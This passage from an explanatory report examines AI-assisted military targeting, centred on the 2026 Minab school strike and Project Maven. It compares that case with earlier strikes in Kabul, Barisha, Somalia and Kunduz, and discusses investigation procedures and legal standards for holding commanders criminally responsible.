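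The launch crew, working only from coordinates, had almost no chance to prevent the deaths. Live video might have shown children leaving and parents arriving, but no report mentions US forces watching the site. The second missile followed too soon for anyone to see what the first had hit and call off the second.

### The team that did not see the list

No member of CENTCOM's civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site. The officials from the inquiry attributed this to staff cuts, which had left the team with one person instead of ten, and to a decision not to involve it in planning and operations. The team's review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. CENTCOM later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News.

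The officials could not say whether the team would have caught the mistake. The team had a better chance than another reader of the target file because its work starts with who lives, studies and works in an area and doesn't depend on the military's label for a building. With only the list from CENTCOM's leaders and a few days, even one person might have checked it against public records of schools and hospitals, which included the Minab school.

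### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, blamed people, not AI. They said intelligence staff overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

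These claims conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because they concern different stages. People created the wrong label and kept it for about a decade, and no published account suggests that software picked the school out of a satellite image. Over-reliance on AI is a possible explanation for why nobody caught the mistake in February. If staff skipped a check because they believed Maven was doing it, that belief would have helped cause the strike even if the software worked as designed. Palantir's statement would also be true in that case, though it leaves open whether the product's design encouraged the belief.

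The file's history is evidence against giving AI a large share of the blame. Reviewers examined the building several times in the years after 2019, presumably without a war about to start, and did not correct the entry. People reading the same record in February might not have caught the error even with more time.

Maven did affect the scale. The inquiry officials said it cut list preparation from hours to minutes, and without it CENTCOM might have had to accept a shorter list for the first day. The school might then have been left off, or it might still have been included because the Guard's navy ranked so high. The Decoder says that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a narrower role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents. Neither claim shows that Claude handled the Minab file.

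None of the people who assign blame here is neutral. Palantir has a product to protect, and officials can deflect blame onto a machine or onto political leaders in a hurry. Bloomberg's sources provide the stronger evidence on what happened inside CENTCOM because they had worked on the inquiry, while Albergotti's article dates from 18 March, about a month before the investigating officer submitted any findings. But Bloomberg's sources were describing a secret report and said there were limits on what they could share, so nobody outside can tell how many people relied on Maven in this way or whether any of them handled this target.

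Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want a similar automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. Either tool might have caught the Minab error if it had access to a recent image, the 2019 note or the school's listing. But neither would catch a school that appears in none of its sources, and automation bias could lead staff to take the absence of a flag as proof that the building is military. Palantir has not published how many errors the new functions catch or miss.

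### The inquiry and the missing review

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missile was American, according to the inquiry officials. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The Pentagon then opened a formal "15-6" investigation, named after the Army regulation that sets the procedure. Lonsdorf (2026) explained on NPR that the investigation was meant to find out how the mistake had happened, since responsibility was no longer much in doubt. The investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

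Cooper ordered the investigation and chose an Air Force general from outside CENTCOM to lead it. That gave the general some independence, but the findings still went to Cooper, whose command had planned the strike. The general submitted them in April, and CENTCOM has held them since.

Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages. By early March they had finished the first two, which cover whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. In the third, DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to three unnamed sources quoted in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" because an earlier DIA assessment, of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, had contradicted the president.

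A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be separate from any agency involved in the strike. That is a fair concern about DIA, which supplied the wrong data and would have been examining its own work. But it doesn't explain why the interviews remained secret even within the military. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see them, although US commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used the lessons to avoid further mistakes.

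### The UN finding

Nearly seven months after the strike, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the non-binding, 18-page report. It also covers a strike in Lamerd, on the same day as the one in Minab, that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people.

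The mission considered the Minab school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a duty that Human Rights Watch (2026) had applied to the strike in March. It also held that this failure "went beyond negligence", because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway. The wording of that last point comes from Kayhan, a hardline Iranian newspaper with an obvious interest in the finding, but Bloomberg's quotation about negligence is consistent with it.

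The public evidence for the first two parts is strong. The third depends on what particular people knew. The reported warnings support it, because an officer who approves a target after being told its file is out of date accepts some risk. But an officer could know that hundreds of files may be old without knowing that one of them probably describes a school. A later section explains what a criminal court would require.

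"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction needs. The mission had asked to visit the site but did not get permission, according to BBC reporting cited by The Jerusalem Post. The United States has replied that it does not target civilians. That does not answer the finding, which concerns an attack launched without adequate checks, whether or not anyone meant to hit a school.

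### The struggle to publish the report

On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to a June statement by Amnesty International USA. The 25 senators asked for the complete report, a public version and a plan to prevent it from happening again, all by 20 July. President Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

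In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources cited in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The investigation was officially still under way, though sources close to it had said months earlier that it was nearly complete.

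That difference affects the bills meant to force the report's release. A provision by Representative Sara Jacobs in the House's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could delay that indefinitely by saying the work is unfinished. A fixed deadline, or a duty to hand over the version submitted in April, would prevent this. Giving the report to a committee also wouldn't make it public. The Senate's draft is meant to force the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a combined text in October.

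The strike also figured in an attempt to impeach Hegseth. In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced eight articles of impeachment. The fourth accused Hegseth of dismantling safeguards for civilians that Congress had required, leading to the school strike. CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* notes that the United States had still not directly accepted responsibility. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to refer the resolution to a committee, which in effect ended it. Hegseth dismissed the charges as "partisan policy disagreements", according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*.

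As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their committee chairs can then subpoena it.

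## Recording decisions and investigating civilian deaths

An investigator needs records made at the time to find out what each officer's screen showed before the Minab strike. Staff forget details and move to other posts, and the software changes. A force therefore has to decide what to record while it is designing the approval process, since it is too late to decide after civilians are reported dead.

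### What a decision record needs

The record for each target should include the version of the software and of any model that labelled or ranked the target, the source of each piece of data and the date someone last observed the place. It should include a copy of what each reviewer's screen displayed, with the reviewer's name and the time they spent on the file. It should also include the doubts staff raised, the alternatives they considered (such as waiting or using a smaller bomb) and the name of the person who approved the attack.

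US forces have apparently lacked records of whether AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024 they struck targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped to identify threats. Late that year the military admitted that one of the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars names one of them as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. CENTCOM later did not know whether AI had played a part, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

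A nearly complete record can also fail. In the invented log below, a staff approves an attack on a clinic mislabelled as an ammunition depot.

| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Software | Version 8.4, recognition model 31; recommends building as depot |
| 14:02 | Data | Database entry edited May 2025; last image taken June 2017 |
| 14:10 | Analyst | Views file for six minutes; writes "east entrance looks new, get a current image" |
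| 14:19 | Lawyer | Views summary for two minutes; no objection if the building is a depot |
| 14:21 | Alternatives | Smaller bomb rejected because it would not penetrate the roof |
| 14:24 | Approving commander | Views approval screen for 50 seconds; approves |
| 14:24 | Approval screen displayed | *Not recorded* |

If the commander's screen displayed the analyst's note, the commander approved the strike despite a specific warning. If the note was two clicks away, the commander may have had no idea that anyone doubted the label, and investigators should ask who designed the screen and why the analyst did not call. Investigators can't tell from the log whether the screen displayed the note. The commander will probably say the note was not visible, the analyst will say anyone could have read it, and both may be sincere. A stored copy of the screen would show what was visible, but not whether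 the commander read it.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Katrina Manson's account of an Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" while knowing little about why the software had flagged each target. A log of his clicks would show that a named person had accepted every target, but not whether he had any information that could have led him to refuse.

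Nobody could type out all these fields for 1,000 targets a day, but software can capture most of them automatically. Only people can record doubts, and they will stop if investigators mainly use the log to find someone to punish. A commander can reduce that risk by answering doubts during the operation. The unit that carried out the strike should not hold the only copy of the log, and the force should keep old software versions, because allegations can surface years later.

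### The Kabul drone strike

The current American rules on investigating civilian deaths grew out of a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. A CENTCOM strike cell in Qatar was trying to stop another attack and had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla. The cell began following a car of that description driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization.

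According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the cell watched Ahmadi for about eight hours and made a series of wrong assumptions. Its analysts thought a package loaded into the car was explosives. A drone then fired a Hellfire missile at the car in the courtyard of his home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Citing CENTCOM documents obtained by The New York Times, Truthout reports that military analysts said within minutes that civilians might have died and assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead, while officials said publicly that they had "no indications" of this. Reporters from The New York Times and The Washington Post then investigated independently and found that Ahmadi had been carrying water, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, General Frank McKenzie, the head of CENTCOM, called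 it a tragic mistake. The Washington Examiner quotes him as saying, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome."

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a further inquiry into the Kabul airstrike by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who was outside CENTCOM. In 45 days, Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and reviewed the intelligence, the video and the cell's communications. A child was visible in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

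Said blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, a man loading containers into a car looks harmless unless the observer has already decided that he is a bomber. McKenzie had denied that the strike was rushed, but Said concluded that the eight-hour timeline made careful analysis difficult, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out.

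Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him attributing the strike to "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". He recommended no discipline but left the decision to commanders. In December 2021 Austin accepted his senior commanders' advice to punish nobody.

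That outcome has a reasonable defense, because the people involved believed they were preventing a second massacre, and analysts who expect punishment for honest mistakes will hide them. But if a process fails because many people each make a small mistake, the officer who runs the process is the obvious person to answer for the failure. McKenzie accepted full responsibility but suffered no formal consequence, so he fulfilled little more than the duty to explain.

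Said's full report is classified, and the Pentagon published only a short fact sheet. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages from CENTCOM's own inquiry, which the newspaper sued to get. No published account says AI selected the car. Said could reconstruct the mistake largely because the video and communications still existed.

### The American procedure after a reported death

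In January 2022, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce harm to civilians and respond to it better. The plan followed that August, and in December 2023 he approved a binding department instruction, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), numbered 3000.17. It requires planners to consider civilians throughout targeting, including by trying to catch misidentified targets and biased thinking, and it sets out how to handle reports of civilian deaths.

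Each regional command must have a civilian harm assessment cell, a team that gathers reports from its own units, intelligence agencies, journalists, aid groups and the public. The cell or another unit first checks whether a US operation took place near the reported time and place. If it finds none, it can recommend closing the case.

If there is a match, reviewers carry out a civilian harm assessment to determine whether US forces "more likely than not" caused the harm, how many people they killed or injured, and why. This standard is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The instruction says reviewers can meet it without examining imagery, so a lack of video is no reason to reject a claim. A finding that civilians died does not imply that anyone broke the law.

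A commander can order a formal investigation after the assessment or instead of it, usually because the case is complex or someone may have committed misconduct. These investigations follow the armed services' rules, such as the Army regulation used for Minab. Staff must report any credible sign of a law-of-war violation up the chain of command. If they find credible information that a crime caused the harm, they must stop the assessment, preserve the evidence and call in criminal investigators. Commanders and, for crimes, the military courts remain responsible for discipline. The instruction also directs commands to leave out findings about individuals when they share lessons from an investigation. This makes it easier to learn from a case but harder to see whether anyone was held accountable.

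The command may respond with an acknowledgement, condolences, medical care or money, even before the assessment is finished. But the commander decides whether to respond, and the instruction gives victims no right they can enforce in court. Even when the military admits killing civilians, it may not contact their relatives. In 2019 it admitted that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child. When a reporter later met their relatives, they were still waiting to hear about an apology and compensation, according to The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims*.

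Commands must publish the status and results of their reviews at least quarterly, with exceptions for matters such as confidential sources and pending cases. They must also keep a minimum set of data on each case, including the date, place, munition, type of targeting, units involved and lessons learned. The list does not mention software, so an assessment can satisfy the instruction without recording whether AI recommended the target.

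### Prompt, independent and effective investigations

The main international guidance is the Minnesota Protocol, a UN manual on investigating potentially unlawful deaths. It calls for prompt, independent and effective investigations that are open to scrutiny. The law of war obliges states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Where an attack appears to have caused casualties but nobody suspects a war crime, the manual recommends assessing the facts, including whether the targeting was accurate.

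| Standard | What the US instruction requires | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A prompt start and timely completion | Long delays, since it sets no general deadline |
| Independent | Reviewers who had no direct part in the strike | Approval of the findings by the commander whose forces carried it out |
| Effective | Use of all reasonably available information | A review that interviews no witnesses, if interviews seem impracticable |
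| Open | Public results every quarter | Withholding a case in exceptional circumstances |

The instruction comes closer to the standard than its critics might expect, at least on paper. Its greatest weakness is independence. A commander who approves the findings may have to accept that his or her own command killed a family, and can send an unwelcome report back for more work. (The unreleased Minab report went to the admiral whose command planned the strike.)

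An effective investigation must make a serious attempt to find out what happened and whether anyone was to blame, but it need not end in punishment. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed many civilians. German prosecutors investigated and closed the case without charges. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found their investigation adequate, partly because there was little prosecutors could do in a war zone.

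### How the Barisha inquiry fell short

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm worker, was on his way home through the nearby village of Barisha in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most American sensors were pointed at the hideout. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Project Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right hand.

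In June 2020 a military review concluded that no civilians had been harmed, because the men in the van had shown hostile intent by driving on after warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined a redacted copy of the review. The shots landed 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van on an unlit road, which at 15 miles per hour gave the driver two or three seconds to react. A pilot had taken a second explosion as proof of weapons on board, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out the evidence that the men were fighters, but CENTCOM later found no record that anyone had produced one.

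The reviewers doubted the accounts given to NPR but apparently never contacted Barakat, and nothing indicates that they visited the site. A visit might have been too dangerous, but they could have safely phoned Barakat. CENTCOM then said it had ordered no formal investigation because the allegations were "not credible". This reasoning was circular, because a formal investigation would have been the best way to test whether the allegations were credible.

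The review also faulted the published photographs for lacking metadata, the embedded details of when and where a picture was taken. Most social media services remove these details. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars researcher, reports that none of 1,300 earlier US reviews seems to have asked for metadata. Pictures that a witness sends to neighbours after escaping a strike could easily lack it.

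NPR had to sue to get the file. The Pentagon reopened the case after NPR's report, but it has never released the result.

On the published facts, AI was not the main cause of the deaths. The software correctly detected a vehicle, and people decided that it was hostile. But the detection mattered, because the troops might otherwise have noticed the van later or not at all. Nobody outside the military knows how the software labelled the van, with what confidence, or whether the commander knew that the alert came from a machine. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026.

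Investigators today may also need the supplier's help to answer such questions. A company can treat its model, settings and logs as trade secrets, and if it has replaced the model since the strike, it may hold the only copy of the old one. Without access, investigators can see the label but can't find out why the software produced it or how often it made the same mistake. The military has to secure that access in the contract, because the supplier has good reason to be cautious after a strike.

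### Cutting the civilian-harm programme

The programme that Austin set up after Kabul had little time to work. Under his successor, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the staff of its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to sources who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. But in July 2026 the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* web page still listed the instruction among the department's policies.

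Hegseth has given general reasons for loosening restraints on the military. In September 2025 he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" and told senior officers there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Pentagon does not seem to have published a detailed case for cutting these teams. A defender of the cuts could argue that commanders already have lawyers and a legal duty to take precautions, so a separate staff duplicates their work and slows it down. But lawyers normally work from the target file and don't look for what it leaves out. The civilian-harm staff also do much of the investigating afterwards, which lawyers can't take over without help.

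The effects on investigations are hard to measure from outside, but there are signs of less openness. DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. AFRICOM counted at least 104 air strikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026.

AFRICOM still answers some questions. In October 2026, 11 months after it carried out strikes near Jamaame in southern Somalia, it told Al Jazeera that the evidence did not meet its standard for linking them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* relays the story and adds that the command did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. AFRICOM's conclusion could be right, because ground fighting was going on in the same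 area and a UN-led monitoring network could not attribute each death either. But nobody else can judge how thorough its review was without knowing what it examined.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars and the news site The Intercept also examined strikes in Somalia to try to find out whether early targeting AI had changed the harm to civilians. Their joint analysis appeared in The Intercept in November 2026 as Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson, Maven's software reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, so the analysis could compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures in the first three rows below. The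 last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 came from an increase in deaths per strike. One would expect more strikes from software meant to find more targets faster. Some early Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, though this figure may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had used drone footage from there for training.

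But the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. The new rules alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table. The Intercept (2019) described an Amnesty International report that linked civilian deaths to the broader mandate, citing an attack that killed three men on 12 November 2017, weeks before Maven arrived.

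The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. But Maven may have contributed by finding targets that the looser rules then allowed commanders to attack.

The counts are also uncertain. Several armed forces carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria risk attributing some strikes by other forces to the United States. AFRICOM's figures, by contrast, were too low. As late as February 2020, it acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in the country, according to The Intercept (2020).

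A better comparison would begin in March 2017, when the looser rules were already in force and Maven was not yet in use, but that leaves only about nine months of strikes to compare with the later period. If the Pentagon disclosed which strikes used AI, researchers could run a much stronger test by comparing strikes with and without it under the same rules and in the same months. They would still have to check whether commanders had used the software for harder targets.

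## Judging whether a commander or operator is to blame

Knowing who approved a strike on the wrong building does not settle whether that person deserves punishment. A prosecutor asks, in order, what the person did, what they knew or intended, what they should have known, and whether a mistake excuses them. The outcome depends heavily on which law applies. The same approval could be not a crime under the Rome Statute, a war crime under the case law of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and a disciplinary offence in many armies.

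### What the person did

The war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute that matter most for targeting are intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects, intentionally attacking protected buildings such as schools and hospitals, and launching an attack while knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. A commander who approves a strike and orders a missile fired has plainly directed an attack, while an analyst who confirmed a label may only have helped.

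Article 25 of the statute, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, makes a person liable for ordering a crime, for assisting with the purpose of facilitating it, or for committing it through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. The purpose requirement protects most analysts and engineers, who want to help find military targets, not to help attack civilians.

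It is harder to prosecute an operator who could have stopped a weapon that picked its own target but did nothing. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that liability for such a failure seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. The Rome Statute punishes the act of directing an attack, whereas the matching crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, so a prosecutor might have an easier case under a national law that follows the Protocol. This problem seldom arises with decision-support software, because somebody has to approve the strike.

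### What the person knew or intended

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

The officer who approved the attack on a clinic that the file called an ammunition depot meant to attack that building, but was not aware of the circumstance that it was a clinic. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, discusses a similar example, in which a drone misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy vehicle and prompts its operator for permission to fire. He concludes that an operator who misses the error will usually lack both the knowledge that the target was civilian and the intent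 to attack civilians. Trusting the software too readily therefore makes a conviction less likely, even though that trust is the reason the operator's check failed.

The case is harder if the officer had doubts. In law, recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. In 2009, at an early stage of the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges of the International Criminal Court held that Article 30 requires something close to certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court kept this narrow reading when it later judged Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. So an officer who thinks there is a one in five chance that the depot is a clinic, and attacks anyway, has probably not committed a crime under the statute.

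Prosecutors have two limited ways to narrow that gap. In several judgments, the court has treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent, though the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area. One scholar cited by Coco proposes treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover an officer who realizes that a building is very probably a clinic and avoids opening the latest photograph so as to be able to deny knowing. The court has not adopted this idea in any case.

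The crime of causing excessive harm depends less on whether the software was right. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes a strike in Gaza in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Israel had located him with an experimental AI tool that analysed his phone calls. Officers approved the attack despite warnings inside the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians along with Biari. Nobody could blame the deaths on a hidden machine error, because people had foreseen the destruction. A footnote to the court's definition of the crime would still require a prosecutor to prove that the commanders themselves judged the harm to be excessive.

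The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) set a wider standard. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that shelled and sniped at the people of Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. According to the tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), his trial judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but excludes mere negligence. If it was unclear whether the victims were civilians, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed they were combatants. The tribunal's appeal judges confirmed the recklessness standard in a later case, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service.

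By this standard, the officer who saw one chance in five of hitting a clinic could well be guilty, but an officer who never thought about the risk would not be. This is a serious limitation when software is involved, because a confident recommendation can keep an officer from considering the risk. Marta Bo found that even lowered standards of fault might not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, according to the Asser Institute's summary of her research, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. The Sarajevo case is also an imperfect guide to a single mistaken strike, since Galić's forces killed and wounded thousands of civilians over two years.

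The UN mission's finding on Minab, that US forces knew of a substantial risk and attacked anyway, describes recklessness. Even if the finding is entirely correct, it would probably not be enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute.

### What the person should have known

A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Negligence does not make someone a war criminal under either the Rome Statute or the Galić judgment, except for commanders, who have special duties. But courts still have to decide what information to hold against an officer, and two passages in a 1948 judgment show how they do it.

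Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army that retreated from Finland into Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to follow by land and sea, so he had his men destroy the housing, roads and ports of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province. The Soviet pursuit was much weaker than he had feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, looking back, the destruction may have been unnecessary, but said it had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was urgently necessary. *The Hostages Trial* (United Nations War Crimes Commission, 1949) reproduces the judgment. Lawyers take from it the Rendulic rule, which is that a commander is judged on the information available when he decided.

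Officers like to cite the rule, and it is fair. In the same judgment, the judges were less sympathetic to generals who said they had not known of killings in territory they occupied. The judges said that a commander must ask for more information if a report is plainly inadequate, and that one who fails to do so "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". They also said that a general could not deny knowing what was in reports sent to his own headquarters.

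The passages distinguish ignorance that a commander could not help from ignorance that the commander caused. Rendulic had no control over the darkness of the Arctic winter, whereas an officer who bypasses a database warning that a target's file is out of date had the means to find out more. The comparison has limits, because the Nuremberg generals had received reports of mass killings for months, while an officer today may have one warning among thousands and a minute to read it. But whoever decided that the officer would have only a minute can't use the lack of time as a defense, as Rendulic used the winter conditions.

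### When a mistake excuses

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake about the facts excuses someone only if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. An officer who sincerely believed an absurd label is not guilty, though the more absurd the label, the less likely judges are to believe the officer was sincere. Under a law that punishes negligence, an unreasonable mistake is no excuse.

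A mistake about the law is a much weaker defence than a mistake about the facts. An officer who knows a building is a school but wrongly thinks that attacking schools near bases is not a crime generally has no defence. Following orders excuses a person only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to attack a supposed depot or to work faster would usually pass that test.

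### When a commander answers for subordinates

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28, military commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to a negligence standard, which makes the doctrine attractive to people who want to hold senior officers to account. Civilian superiors have more protection, because they must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

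Military writers often use the phrase "command responsibility" more loosely. The Cove, for instance, describes a commander who must "exercise command responsibility" for AI recommendations he or she did not build or review. Approving such a recommendation is the commander's own decision, so a court would judge it under the ordinary rules on intent and knowledge.

The doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate. If an analyst honestly mistook a clinic for a depot, the analyst committed no war crime, so the superior had no crime to prevent or punish. Perversely, a general who keeps subordinates so rushed and ill-informed that they suspect nothing is safer from prosecution than one whose subordinates understand what they are doing.

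Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose to get round this by reading "crime" as a forbidden act, whoever or whatever carried it out and in whatever state of mind. Coco finds the idea appealing but notes that no court has accepted it. Under Article 25, a prosecutor could instead argue that the general committed the crime through an innocent subordinate. But then the general must personally have had full intent and knowledge, so the lower standard would not apply.

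### Military offences and the Kunduz strike

Military law includes offences that are easier to prove than war crimes. In American military law, a service member is guilty of dereliction of duty if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether on purpose, through neglect or through blameworthy inefficiency. Someone who tried properly but lacked the ability is not guilty. Prosecutors do not have to prove, for example, that the accused knew a targeted building was a clinic. Commanders can also impose lesser penalties without a trial.

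The 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz is a good test of these categories because the military published more about it than about most strikes. An American AC-130 gunship hit the hospital at night while supporting US and Afghan troops. The hospital was about 400 metres from the intended target and roughly matched the description the crew had. It was on the no-strike list, and MSF had given its coordinates to US officials. But according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew could not readily check the list during the flight and could not see a medical symbol in the dark.

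The firing began at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff started calling American officials at about 2:19. Nobody was sure at first whose weapons were hitting the hospital, and the message passed through several levels of command before the ground commander stopped the attack at about 2:38. Investigators found that several people took inadequate steps in those 19 minutes. They blamed human error, equipment failures, fatigue and high tempo.

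The penalties for the 16 service members included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining (CENTCOM, 2016). One of the 16 was a general. A reprimand can end an officer's hopes of promotion, but Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* that none of the 16 faced a court-martial.

The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved in the Kunduz hospital strike had violated the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He did not consider this a war crime, a label that CENTCOM said is "typically reserved for intentional acts". According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), General Joseph Votel went further, telling reporters that because the attack was unintentional, it was neither a war crime nor a potential court-martial offence. Common Dreams (2016)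 reported that human rights groups called the outcome "an affront" to justice.

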